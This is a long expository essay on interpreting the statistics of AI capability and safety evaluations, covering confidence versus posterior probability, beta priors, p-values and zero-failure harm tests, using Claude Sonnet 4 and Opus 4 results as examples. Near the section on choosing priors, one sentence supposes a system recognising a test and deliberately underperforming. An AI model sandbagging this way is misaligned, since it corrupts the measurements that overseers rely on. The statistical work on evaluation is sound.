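| Between the bubbles | 1 to 1.5 (5%) | −3.5 to 6 (100%) |
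| Between the bubbles, impossible positions removed | 1 to 1.5 (5%) | 1 to 1.5 (100%) |
| Bayesian | −1.1 to 3.6 (50%) | 1.1 to 1.4 (50%) |

The third procedure gives the same interval, 1 to 1.5, in both cases. That interval contains the hatch about one time in twenty when the bubbles are close together, but is certain to contain it when they are far apart. A rescuer who knew only the interval and its 50% confidence level could not tell which case applied.

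Morey and colleagues define the "fundamental confidence fallacy" as the belief that a procedure's coverage is also the probability that one of its observed intervals contains the true value. They show that this belief leads to a contradiction even without the table. The four intervals from any pair of bubbles are nested. If each had a 50% probability of containing the hatch, the space between the narrowest and the widest would have zero probability of containing it. A rescuer who always chose the narrowest would be right less than half the time, while believing that her chance was 50%.

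They know of only two general ways to avoid such contradictions. One is Neyman's, which is never to attach a probability to a particular interval, and the other is to calculate a posterior from all the data. The Bayesian row of the table stays at 50% because the Bayesian procedure uses the distance between the bubbles.

Lee accepts that some intervals contain clues of this kind and that the probability should then change. His general rule is to use information from the trial only when it reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Taken literally, this rule gives the wrong answer in the gauge example. Two equal readings should lower the probability from 75% to 50%, but because that increases uncertainty, a person following the rule would stay at 75%.

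### Confidence that survives the bets

The examples show that coverage alone doesn't make a confidence level a reasonable degree of belief. Pawitan and colleagues call a confidence level epistemic if it is a reasonable degree of belief that the observed interval contains the true value. A level passes their test if no one could exploit a person who used it as a betting price.

Their version of the game includes a market of well-informed bettors. In their example, two observations are each θ − 1, θ or θ + 1 with equal probability, where θ is a whole number. The interval from the smaller observation to the larger contains θ in 7 out of 9 cases. If the observations are 3 and 5, θ must be 4, so these bettors will pay a dollar for a ticket worth a dollar if the interval contains θ. Someone who sells that ticket for 78 cents because the coverage is 7/9 gives the buyer a certain profit of 22 cents.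 If both observations are 3, the interval contains θ only a third of the time, and 78 cents is far too much to pay for the ticket.

They prove that confidence has no relevant subsets if it uses the full likelihood, the function that gives the probability of the whole data set for each possible true value. For a continuous measurement with one unknown, confidence uses the full likelihood if the interval comes from a sufficient statistic. When no single sufficient statistic exists, the tester may be able to condition on an ancillary statistic, a feature of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown value. The gap between the two observations is ancillary, and so is the number of tasks when a coin flip decides it. Conditioning means reporting the coverage among data sets with the same value of the ancillary statistic, such as the 90% for the 25-task tests.

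This is the strongest defence of the official's argument, because it replaces "nothing known marks this case as special" with something a statistician can check. But Pawitan and colleagues assume in their proof that every bettor knows only the test results and the statistical model. Bettors on Claude Sonnet 4 would also have read the rest of its system card, so their price would differ from one based on 29 deduplication trials alone.

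The theorem also excludes some very common methods. Buehler and a colleague showed in 1963 that the usual interval for an average has relevant subsets when the spread of the data is also unknown. For counts of successes, coverage can't equal the stated level at every true rate, so the match is only approximate. Because recognisable subsets are common, *Coherent frequentism* (2009) treats the level fixed before the data are seen as an approximation to the confidence appropriate afterwards, and leaves more careful conditioning for situations that call for it. That seems sensible when the approximation is good, which an official can check by comparing the level with a posterior.

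### When the numbers agree

In many ordinary problems, a 95% confidence interval also has a posterior probability close to 95%. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why. As the sample grows, the likelihood concentrates in a narrow peak around the true value. Any smooth prior is almost flat across that peak, so it hardly affects the posterior, which approaches a bell curve centred on the estimate with the same standard error a frequentist would use.

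If an AI model passes 620 of 1,000 tasks, the textbook 95% confidence interval for its pass rate is about 59% to 65%. A Bayesian who starts with all rates equally likely gets about the same interval. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the two approaches approximately agree in large samples if the statistical model is correct, the number of unknowns is fixed, the prior doesn't rule out the true value, and the true value isn't at the edge of its possible range. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a rate so close to zero that even thousands of trials are a small sample.

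For smaller samples, some priors bring the posterior closer to the confidence level than others. B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed in 1963 that, for continuous data with one unknown, the best is a prior Harold Jeffreys had already proposed for other reasons. With most smooth priors, the coverage of a one-sided Bayesian limit differs from its stated probability by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the sample size. With Jeffreys's prior, the difference shrinks like 1/n, so statisticians call it a matching prior. For a success rate θ, it is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

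A matching prior makes the degree of belief agree with the confidence level, but that is no reason to believe the prior. An official who has evidence that most systems fail a test shouldn't adopt a prior that peaks near 100% just because it reproduces the confidence level.

### The prior behind Sonnet 4's p-value

For some tests, the p-value exactly equals a posterior probability under a particular prior, so someone who reads the p-value as a credence is adopting that prior. Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29 trials, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.21. This is exactly the posterior probability that its success rate θ is at or below 20%, under a prior proportional to 1/θ.

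The likelihood of eight successes and 21 failures is proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)²¹. Multiplying it by the prior gives the shape of the posterior:

(1/θ) × θ⁸(1 − θ)²¹ = θ⁷(1 − θ)²¹.

The area under this curve up to 20% equals the p-value, which can be shown with 29 random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted by size. If the eighth smallest is at θ, seven numbers are below θ and 21 are above it, so the probability curve for its position is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)²¹, the same as the posterior. The eighth smallest is at or below 0.2 exactly when at least eight of the 29 numbers are, and each number has a 20% chance of that. The area is therefore the probability of eight or more successes in 29 trials at a rate of 20%, which is the p-value, 0.21. The formulas for counts in Pawitan and colleagues' appendix contain the same relation.

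A prior proportional to 1/θ strongly favours low rates. It gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 10% to 100%. It has so much weight near zero that the total is infinite, so nobody could hold it as a set of credences before the test. Other priors give different answers for the same eight successes.

| Prior for the true rate θ | Posterior probability that the rate is 20% or lower |
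|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/θ | 21% |
| Proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) (Jeffreys) | 15% |
| Equal for all rates | 13% |
| Proportional to 1/(1 − θ) | 11% |

All four priors are general-purpose and were chosen without any knowledge of AI systems, yet the probabilities they give still differ by a factor of almost two. With 62 passes in 100, the differences are smaller. The p-value for the hypothesis that the pass rate is 50% or lower is 1.0%, and the posterior probability of that hypothesis is 0.8% under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

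The other one-sided p-value, which tests the hypothesis that the rate is 20% or higher, is the probability of eight or fewer successes, 0.89. If both p-values were credences, the official would be 21% sure that the rate is at most 20% and 89% sure that it is at least 20%. These add up to 110% because both calculations include the 10% probability of exactly eight successes. No single prior gives both figures, since 0.89 requires a prior proportional to 1/(1 − θ).

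The exact 95% interval for Sonnet 4, from 12.7% to 47.2%, uses one of the two priors for its lower end and the other for its upper end, so it is slightly too wide for anyone whose prior lies between them. Someone who initially considered all rates equally likely should be about 97% sure that the interval contains the true rate.

### Intervals picked out for crossing a line

Even a procedure without relevant subsets can mislead an official who sees only some of its results. In the invented example, 900 of the 1,000 systems have a true rate of exactly 50% and the other 100 have a true rate of 65%. Each system attempts 100 tasks, and the tester calculates a textbook 95% interval from its results. About 94% of the 1,000 intervals contain the system's true rate, which is close to the stated level.

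Now suppose the official receives a report only when the whole interval is above 50%, which takes at least 60 passes. About 26 of the 900 systems at 50% reach that score by luck, and about 87 of the 100 systems at 65% reach it too, so she receives about 113 reports. All 26 intervals from the systems at 50% miss the true rate, because she sees only intervals that lie entirely above 50%. About three or four of the other 87 also miss, because they lie entirely above 65%. Only about 74% of the intervals she receives contain the true rate, although each is labeled "95%".

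The calculations are correct, but lucky draws are over-represented among the intervals that cross the line, and the data show which intervals those are. How much the coverage falls depends on the mix of systems. If all 1,000 had a true rate of 65%, about 96% of the selected intervals would contain it. A selection can therefore do a lot of harm in practice without being a relevant subset in Buehler's sense.

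In 2005 Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a correction. If someone selects R results out of m and wants on average no more than 5% of the selected intervals to miss, the tester should calculate each at a confidence level of

1 − 0.05 × R ÷ m.

With 113 selected out of 1,000, the corrected confidence level is 99.4%. The wider intervals extend 2.77 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, and only about four of the 113 miss the true value. To apply the correction, the official has to know about all 1,000 tests, including the 887 that nobody reported to her. The same problem arises when a developer runs ten versions of an evaluation and publishes the most striking one, or when a newspaper covers only the systems that crossed a threshold.

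### A checklist

An official who wants to use a reported confidence level as her own degree of belief can check six conditions. The right-hand column shows how they apply to Sonnet 4's eight successes in 29 trials.

| Condition | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|
| The trials fit the statistical model: they were independent, had one fixed success rate, and ended for a reason unrelated to the results. | Uncertain. The official should ask how Anthropic chose the number 29. |
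| The calculation uses all the information in the data. | Partly. The count ignores how close each program's F1 score came to the 80% mark. |
| No visible feature of the data shifts the coverage in the same direction for every true rate. | Roughly. The exact interval covers at least 95% at every rate, so it errs towards caution. |
| Reasonable priors lead to nearly the same posterior. | No. Four general-purpose priors give between 11% and 21% for a rate of 20% or lower. |
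| She has no other evidence about the system's true rate. | No. Anthropic published results from many other tests. |
| Nobody selected the result because of what it showed. | Yes, if she considers all of Anthropic's rule-out tests. No, if she looks only at those where the system crossed the threshold. |

If her only problem is that priors differ or that she has other evidence, she can calculate a posterior from a prior she is willing to defend. If the trials were not independent or the developer left out unfavourable results, a better prior won't help, and she needs the missing details from the developer before she states any probability about the system.

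## How to calculate the probability that one system exceeds a threshold

An official who wants the probability that a system exceeds a threshold has to calculate a posterior probability. She states a hypothesis about the true rate, writes down what she believed about that rate before the test, and multiplies this prior by the probability of the test result at each possible rate. She then reports the answer and how much it would change under other reasonable priors. For a count of successes, a single spreadsheet formula can do the calculation.

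One example is the hypothesis that Claude Sonnet 4's true rate on Anthropic's data-deduplication task is above 20%. This hypothesis concerns only repeated attempts at that task, not engineering work in general.

### Updating a prior with a count

Let θ be the true rate. A prior for θ is a curve over the range from 0 to 1, and the area under any stretch of it is the credence that the true rate lies there. Statisticians often use beta distributions, because they are easy to update. The curve for Beta(a, b) is proportional to

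θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1).

The average of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a ÷ (a + b), and the distribution gets narrower as a + b grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, which makes all rates equally likely. Beta(2, 18) has an average of 10% and puts most of its weight on low rates.

The probability of k successes in n independent trials is proportional to θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). Multiplying this by the prior gives

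θ^(a + k − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b + n − k − 1),

which is another beta curve. The posterior is therefore Beta(a + k, b + n − k): the official adds the successes to a and the failures to b.

Sonnet 4 had 8 successes and 21 failures, which update a flat prior to Beta(9, 22). The probability that its true success rate is above 20% is the area under this curve to the right of 0.2, which is 0.87. The Excel formula =1-BETA.DIST(0.2,9,22,TRUE) calculates this area. Claude Opus 4 had 15 successes and 31 failures, which update the same prior to Beta(16, 32), and the probability that its true rate is above 20% is 0.98.

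An official who started with Beta(2, 18) would get Beta(10, 39) for Sonnet 4 and a probability of only 0.50. The posterior average, (a + k) ÷ (a + b + n), is a weighted average of the prior's 10% and the observed 27.6%. The prior counts as much as 20 trials and the data consist of 29, so the posterior average is 20.4%, almost exactly at the threshold.

| Prior | Credence before the test that the rate is above 20% | After Sonnet 4's 8 of 29 | After Opus 4's 15 of 46 |
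|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Beta(1, 4), average 20% | 41% | 80% | 97% |
| Beta(2, 18), average 10% | 8% | 50% | 86% |
| Beta(10, 90), average 10% | 0.3% | 3% | 18% |

The seemingly neutral flat prior gives an 80% probability that the system exceeds the threshold before any trials, because 80% of the possible rates are above 20%. Sonnet 4's trials raised that probability only to 87%, but under the Beta(2, 18) prior they raised it from 8% to 50%. An official who reports a posterior probability should therefore also report the prior probability, or readers will mistake the prior's contribution for evidence from the test.

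A posterior probability also changes gradually as a score crosses the threshold, while a raw comparison switches from one verdict to the other. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ask in *HiBayES*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, whether a score of 24.9% is really harmless and 25.1% risky when the threshold is 25%. In the deduplication test, going from five to six successes in 29 trials reverses the raw verdict, but under a flat prior it raises the probability of exceeding that test's threshold only from 43% to 61%.

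The middle 95% of the posterior, Beta(9, 22), runs from 14.7% to 45.9%. Statisticians call this range a credible interval. Someone who holds the prior and accepts the statistical model can be 95% sure that the true rate is inside it.

### When few systems are dangerous

Reports often omit the count and state only whether a system crossed a cut-off. The official can still calculate a probability if she knows how often the test flags dangerous systems, how often it flags safe ones, and what share of systems are dangerous (the base rate).

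Suppose 5% of systems are dangerous, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Of 1,000 systems, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. On average, the test flags 40 of the dangerous systems and 47.5 of the safe ones. The probability that a flagged system is dangerous is therefore 40 ÷ 87.5, or about 46%.

With odds, the calculation is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

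At a base rate of 5%, the prior odds that a system is dangerous are 1 to 19. A flag is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 times as probable for a dangerous system as for a safe one, so the posterior odds are 16 to 19, a probability of about 46%. If 1% of systems were dangerous, a flagged system would have a 14% probability of being dangerous, and if half were, the probability would be 94%. At the 5% base rate, a system that the test doesn't flag has about a 1% probability of being dangerous.

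The ratio of 16 applies only when we know that the system crossed the cut-off but not by how much. In *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) recommend using the power divided by the false-alarm rate before the experiment and the Bayes factor afterwards. The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio for the actual data. If a hypothesis allows several true rates, its likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over those rates.

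The exact number of successes can give a very different probability from the fact that a system was flagged. Suppose that safe systems succeed in 20% of deduplication trials and dangerous ones in 35%, and that the test flags any system with 15 or more successes in 46 trials. Dangerous systems are flagged about 68% of the time and safe ones 3%, so a flag is 22.5 times as probable for a dangerous system. But Opus 4 had exactly 15 successes, and that count is only 7.1 times as probable for a dangerous system. If 5% of systems are dangerous, the probability that the system is dangerous is 54% given only the flag and 27% given the count. A result that only just reaches the cut-off is weaker evidence of danger than the average result that reaches it, so an official should ask for the count.

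### How much a p-value of 0.05 can prove

If the report contains only a p-value, *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) offers a way to convert it into a limit on the odds. The method applies when the hypothesis being tested, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, is precise, such as a true rate of exactly 20%.

If the null is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it is false, small p-values are more common. A simple way to describe this is a curve of the form ξ × p^(ξ − 1), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller ξ means more small p-values. The value of ξ that makes the observed p-value most probable is −1 ÷ ln p. Substituting it shows that the data can't favour the alternative by more than 1 to

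−e × p × ln p,

where e is about 2.718 and p is below 1 ÷ e, or about 0.37. At p = 0.05 this is 2.718 × 0.05 × 3.00, or 0.41. If the null and the alternative were equally likely beforehand, the null keeps a probability of at least 0.41 ÷ 1.41, or 29%. At p = 0.01 it keeps at least 11%, and at p = 0.001 at least 1.8%.

With a base rate of 5%, this calculation gives a system whose p-value is exactly 0.05 at most an 11% probability of being dangerous. The earlier figure of 46% was higher because it covered every flagged system, including those with p-values far below 0.05.

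The bound depends on the assumed family of curves, but p-values and posteriors differ whichever family is assumed. For a bell-curve measurement 1.96 standard errors from the null, the two-sided p-value is 0.05. The best-fitting alternative puts the true value exactly at the measurement, which makes the data 6.8 times as probable as the null does. Starting from even odds, the null therefore still has a 13% probability, even against an alternative chosen after seeing the data to fit it best. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, found lower bounds much larger than the p-value for wide classes of priors, in both bell-curve and success-count problems. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, called p-values and evidence irreconcilable.

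More data can widen the gap between a p-value and the probability that the tested hypothesis is true. Suppose an official starts with a 50% credence that a system's pass rate is exactly 50% and spreads the rest evenly over all rates. After 60 passes in 100 tasks, the two-sided p-value is 0.057 and her credence in exactly 50% is 52%. After 5,098 passes in 10,000 tasks, the p-value is similar, at 0.051, but her credence is 92%. It is higher because the observed rate of 50.98% is very close to 50% and far from most of the other rates she considered possible.

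### One-sided questions

This conflict depends on giving a lot of credence to one exact value. George Casella and Roger Berger answered James Berger and Sellke in the same journal issue. They studied one-sided hypotheses, such as "20% or lower" against "above 20%", with priors that treat the two sides alike. For many classes of such priors, the lowest possible posterior probability of the null is at or below the p-value, so a p-value can reasonably approximate a posterior probability. They also objected that half the credence is usually far too much to put on a single point.

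The probability can depend heavily on the choice of prior. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.030. Under a flat prior, the probability that its true rate is 20% or lower is 1.7%. If the official instead puts half her credence on exactly 20% and spreads the other half evenly over the rates above it, then after the same result she should give exactly 20% a probability of 39%.

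The one-sided version makes sense for most capability thresholds, since nobody thinks a system's true rate is likely to be exactly 20.000%. Giving one exact value a substantial probability makes more sense when a change could have had no effect at all. For example, a developer that changes only a system's tone may have left its hacking ability exactly as it was. The bound was meant to prevent an official from reading a p-value of 0.05 as strong evidence that the ability changed in such a case.

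The one-sided result also doesn't make every p-value equal to the official's own posterior probability. Sonnet 4's p-value of 0.21 matches the posterior under a prior proportional to 1/θ, which few people would hold. Casella and Berger's priors give equal probability to both sides of the threshold, so they leave out any knowledge that systems over the threshold are rare.

### Earlier systems

The most obvious source for a prior is the record of similar systems on the same test. If their true rates have an average m and a standard deviation s, the beta distribution that matches them has

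a + b = m(1 − m) ÷ s² − 1.

If the average rate is 10% and the standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points, a + b is about 20 and the prior is Beta(2, 18). The standard deviation should be that of the true rates. Observed rates vary more because of sampling luck, so using their standard deviation makes the prior too wide.

The official also has to decide which systems count as similar, so she faces the reference class problem again. The problem is worse in AI because new systems are usually more capable than old ones. A prior built from last year's systems will tend to be too low, which makes a rule-out test more likely to clear a system that exceeds the threshold. She can raise the prior's average to allow for the trend or reduce a + b so that the old results carry less weight. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which extends the beta calculation to answers with several grades, supports reusing earlier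 evidence "when justified", but most of the difficulty is in deciding when it is justified.

Results from earlier systems can also show how informative each question is. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, asked six OpenAI systems 50 questions, ten times each. The six success rates, from 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 82% for o1, divide ability into seven ranges. A new system's answers determine the probability that it belongs in each range. Solving a question that most of the six fail counts for more than solving an easy one, so two systems with the same score can end up in different ranges.

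With 20 questions, the most likely range for each of five new systems had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, the distribution was much less decisive. Xiao and colleagues use a flat prior over ability and put what they know about the six systems into the likelihood. This may be easier to defend to a sceptical developer, because anyone can repeat the measurements. But the calculation assumes that a system's answers to different questions are independent once its ability is known. A system that is good at mathematics but poor at biology violates this assumption, and the stated 65% may then be too high.

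### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the prior and the individual rates together. It treats the rates in a group as draws from a common distribution and uses the whole group to estimate that distribution's average and spread. Each estimate then moves towards the group's average, and estimates based on fewer trials move further. If the group's distribution were Beta(2, 18), which has an average of 10%, Sonnet 4's estimate, based on 29 trials, would move 41% of the way from its observed rate to 10%, and Opus 4's, based on 46 trials, would move 30% of the way.

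HiBayES is the UK AI Security Institute's software for models of this kind. The groups can be systems from one developer, tasks in one field or repeated attempts at one task. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it especially for tests with fewer than 20 results. Such small tests have become common because a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. A hierarchical model estimated its success rates at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Pooling all the answers gives an overall rate of about 78%, mostly because there were more than five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two fields, with an interval wide enough to span both. The pooled rate would therefore exceed a 75% threshold, while the hierarchical estimate would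 fall below it. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the pooled rate describes a user who asks mostly reasoning questions, and the hierarchical estimate gives both fields equal weight. Whoever writes the rule has to specify which measure it uses.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with three simpler methods. On an agentic test, the models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Stability is useful, but it is weaker evidence for a method than accuracy, because an estimate that ignored the data would be perfectly stable.

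In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues count two systems as performing equivalently if one system's interval lies wholly inside the other's. Readers using this rule can mistake a lack of data for evidence of equality, because a badly measured system has a wide interval that can easily contain a narrow one. Calculating the probability that one system's true rate is higher than the other's avoids this problem. Under flat priors, the probability that Opus 4's true rate on the deduplication task is higher than Sonnet 4's is about 66%, which indicates neither equivalence nor a clear difference.

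### Expert judgement and the clinical precedent

When there are no comparable systems, the prior has to come from people. If an expert expects a rate of about 10% and is 92% sure that it is below 20%, the prior is close to Beta(2, 18). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) collects judgements on a larger scale with the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see each other's and revise their own. It uses panels of human experts and of language models, and feeds their estimates into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that runs from test scores to expected harm.

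Language models make it practical to collect such estimates for many scenarios. But the models may share training data and therefore errors, so ten models that agree shouldn't count as ten experts. Human experts share sources too, but an analyst can ask each of them what they have seen that the others haven't.

Good priors are easier to find in medicine. In 2021, Erik van Zwet and colleagues collected 23,551 results from the Cochrane database of clinical trials. They estimated the distribution of true effects relative to their standard errors, and proposed using it to adjust the result of any new trial. By their estimate, a result that just reaches significance at the 5% level overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7. Anyone who uses such a prior can defend it as a measured frequency.

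AI evaluation has nothing comparable yet. A few developers publish results on tests that they retire once systems pass them too easily, as Anthropic did with the deduplication test. A shared archive of counts from every system on every threshold test, including unremarkable results, would improve the official's posterior more than a better formula would.

### How the intervals perform in small tests

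A frequentist can check the coverage of Bayesian intervals too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) did this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result behind the textbook formula's bell curve.) They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions).

With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Much of the shortfall comes from true rates near 0 or 1. A system with a true rate of 2% has no successes in about 13% of 100-question tests, and the formula then produces an interval of zero width at 0%. Bayesian intervals with a flat prior came close to the stated level at every test size.

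The Wilson interval, a frequentist method from 1927, did too. It calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. For Sonnet 4, the Wilson interval runs from 14.7% to 45.7%, almost the same as the Bayesian one. The exact interval, from 12.7% to 47.2%, is wider than both.

The main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same flat prior that the method assumed. When the two match, 95% credible intervals must contain the true rate exactly 95% of the time on average. A more informative check kept the flat prior in the analysis but drew the true rates from other distributions, such as one concentrated around 83%. The Bayesian intervals then tended to be too wide, though this problem faded fairly quickly with more questions. These results are reassuring about flat priors, but they don't test a confident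 prior that is wrong. For example, with a Beta(10, 90) prior and true rates near 40%, the intervals from a 29-trial test would nearly always miss the true rate.

The Bayesian advantage was clearer for grouped questions, such as those that share a passage in a reading test. Only the Bayesian method that modeled the groups had the right coverage at all the sizes tested. The evidence is less settled for comparisons of two systems on the same questions. Arawjo, who tested many methods for his software package evalstats, found that a frequentist interval from Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian one from Bowyer and colleagues, and was much faster to compute.

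Testers can also use Bayesian methods to decide when to stop. *Don't Pass@k* proposes adding samples until the credible interval narrows to a width chosen in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) develops a rule for ending an evaluation early, and checks it by comparing full 2,000-trial runs with the same runs cut off where the rule would have ended them.

### Why evalstats stays frequentist

Arawjo concedes that posterior probabilities are closer to what people think a confidence interval means, that Bayesian inference can be more principled in small studies, and that one of the intervals he recommends is Bayesian. He keeps a frequentist framing because priors can be hard for users to construct, some Bayesian intervals in his simulations were too wide, many Bayesian methods need a lot of computation, and several of his intended audiences may expect p-values and confidence intervals.

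These reasons make sense for a package that has to choose a method automatically for thousands of users. They matter less for an official with one system and one count, because the beta calculation takes no noticeable time and she isn't writing for a journal. Choosing a prior is still difficult, and the problem is more serious for her because whoever supplies the numbers may have a stake in the answer.

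### Choosing a prior to get an answer

A developer that wanted Sonnet 4 to be under the 20% threshold could choose a Beta(10, 90) prior and correctly calculate a 3% probability that it was over. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors partly to avoid disputes over the choice of prior, and acknowledge that an unjustified prior can bias the result.

Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is at least stated openly, so others can criticise it. That is a good answer only if the developer also publishes the counts. Readers need the numbers 8 and 29 to recalculate the 3% with their own prior, which takes about a minute.

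A sensitivity range shows how much the result depends on the prior. For Sonnet 4, the first three priors in the table give probabilities of 50% to 87%, so these trials don't settle whether it exceeds the threshold. For Opus 4, they give 86% to 98%. The official can also work backwards from a given probability to the prior it would require. With a prior average of 10%, the prior must carry the weight of 20 earlier trials to bring Sonnet 4's probability down to 50%, and 100 to bring it down to 3%. She can then ask the developer for evidence worth 100 trials.

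The data can also cast doubt on a prior. If Beta(10, 90) described systems like Sonnet 4, only about 1.5% of them would succeed eight or more times in 29 trials. Under Beta(2, 18), about 5.5% would. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a related check, simulating results from the prior before the test to see whether they look plausible.

Pre-registration means that the developer files the hypothesis, prior, number of trials and scoring rule before the test, so the developer can't choose the prior that gives the best answer after seeing the results. But a developer can still register a favourable prior, perhaps after private trials that it never mentions. A regulator could avoid this by setting one prior for every developer, or by requiring a result to hold across a fixed set of priors. How high the posterior must be before the regulator acts is a separate question that depends on the consequences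 of error.

None of this protects against a bad likelihood, because every row of the table uses the same one. If Opus 4's 46 trials were so alike that they carried only as much information as 23 independent ones, the probability that it is under the threshold would roughly triple under a flat prior, from 2% to 6%, and trying other priors would not reveal the error. If a system recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, more trials would just lead officials with very different priors to agree on the wrong rate.

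## What a test with no failures shows about a rare harm

A test for a rare harm often ends without a single harmful result, unlike Claude Sonnet 4's deduplication trials, which had both successes and failures. Suppose a tester draws 520 harmful requests at random from a large stock, sends each to a system once, and gets no harmful answer. (AdvBench, a widely used public collection, has 520 prompts.) The textbook formula then gives a confidence interval of zero width at 0%, although 520 trials can't show that a harm never happens.

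### The rule of three

A better method is to work out how high the true rate could be before a clean result would become surprising. If the true rate is θ and the trials are independent, the probability of no harm in n trials is (1 − θ)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for θ gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system has no failures in 520 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is the bound because a system with that rate would have no failures in 5% of such tests, and a system with a higher rate would do so less often.

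The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small θ the logarithm of 1 − θ is close to −θ, so the bound is about 3 ÷ n. For 520 trials that is 0.58%. Kaur credits the formal treatment to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983 under the title "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" The rule also gives the number of trials needed for a chosen bound. For a bound of one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures.

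The bound is not an estimate of the rate. The system might never give a harmful answer, or it might give one for every 200 requests of this kind. Over a million such requests, a rate within the bound could produce anywhere from no harmful answers to about 5,700.

Like any confidence level, the 95% describes the method, not the probability that this system's failure rate is below 0.57%. An official who starts with a flat prior should end up 95% sure that the rate is below 0.573%, which is nearly the same bound. But a flat prior gives 99.4% of its weight to rates above 0.57%, which is a strange belief about a harm that everyone expects to be rare. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, and it is too low if the 520 prompts are variations on a few themes.

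### How far a clean result should move a belief

Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, measures the evidence in a clean result with a likelihood ratio. Let p_u be a rate that would be unacceptable and p_s a lower rate that would be acceptable. The probability of n clean trials under the first rate, divided by the probability under the second, is

[(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)]^n.

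In 520 trials, a system with the unacceptable rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result 59% of the time, and one with the acceptable rate of 0.05% would do so 77% of the time. The first probability divided by the second is also 0.77. An official who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should afterwards give the unacceptable rate a probability of 0.77 ÷ 1.77, or 43.5%, only slightly below the 50% she started with.

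Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one because that is the reduction most often claimed in safety reports. Rates that close are hard to tell apart, but a wider gap doesn't help much. Even if the acceptable system never caused harm, the same 520 clean trials would still leave a 37% probability that the rate was 0.1%.

For more common harms, a test with no failures is strong evidence. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, which lowers a 50% probability to about 7%. The table gives the number of failure-free trials a tester needs at different rates.

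| Unacceptable rate | Trials for a 95% upper bound below that rate | Trials to cut the odds tenfold, compared with half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that no one could afford more than 100,000 independent trials. If the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test that large with no failures would not halve the odds that the model's rate is unacceptable. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons-related harm is that rare, since those rates are disputed and largely unmeasured.

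Kaur also uses these ratios to defend safety tests against critics who consider them almost worthless, and argues that above a certain rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, it is 1.4 times as strong. But both results then favour the lower rate, because a system with a rate of 1% would give about five harmful answers in 520 trials. With 520 trials, a single harmful answer both favours the unacceptable rate and is weaker evidence than a clean result only when the unacceptable rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur notes that a harmful answer can favour the lower rate, but a reader of the headline claim could easily miss this.

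The comparison also changes if the official wants to know whether the system can produce the harmful answer at all. A single harmful answer that testers can reproduce shows that it can, but they can't rule it out, however many trials they run without seeing one.

### What "false certification" is a probability of

Kaur calls the 59% a "false-certification probability" and correctly defines it as the probability that a system with a true rate of 0.1% gets through 520 trials without a harmful answer. But the name makes it easy to transpose the conditional, and a hurried official will read it as a 59% probability that a system with a clean result is unsafe.

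The probability that a system with no failures is unsafe depends on how common unsafe systems are, as does the share of rejections that are wrong. Suppose 1,000 systems take the test, of which 100 are unsafe, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 900 are safe, with a failure rate of 0.05%. About 59 of the unsafe systems and 694 of the safe ones will have no failures, so only about 8% of the systems with no failures are unsafe.

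| Unsafe systems among those tested | Unsafe systems that come through clean | Clean systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 8% |
| 50% | 59% | 44% |
| 90% | 59% | 87% |

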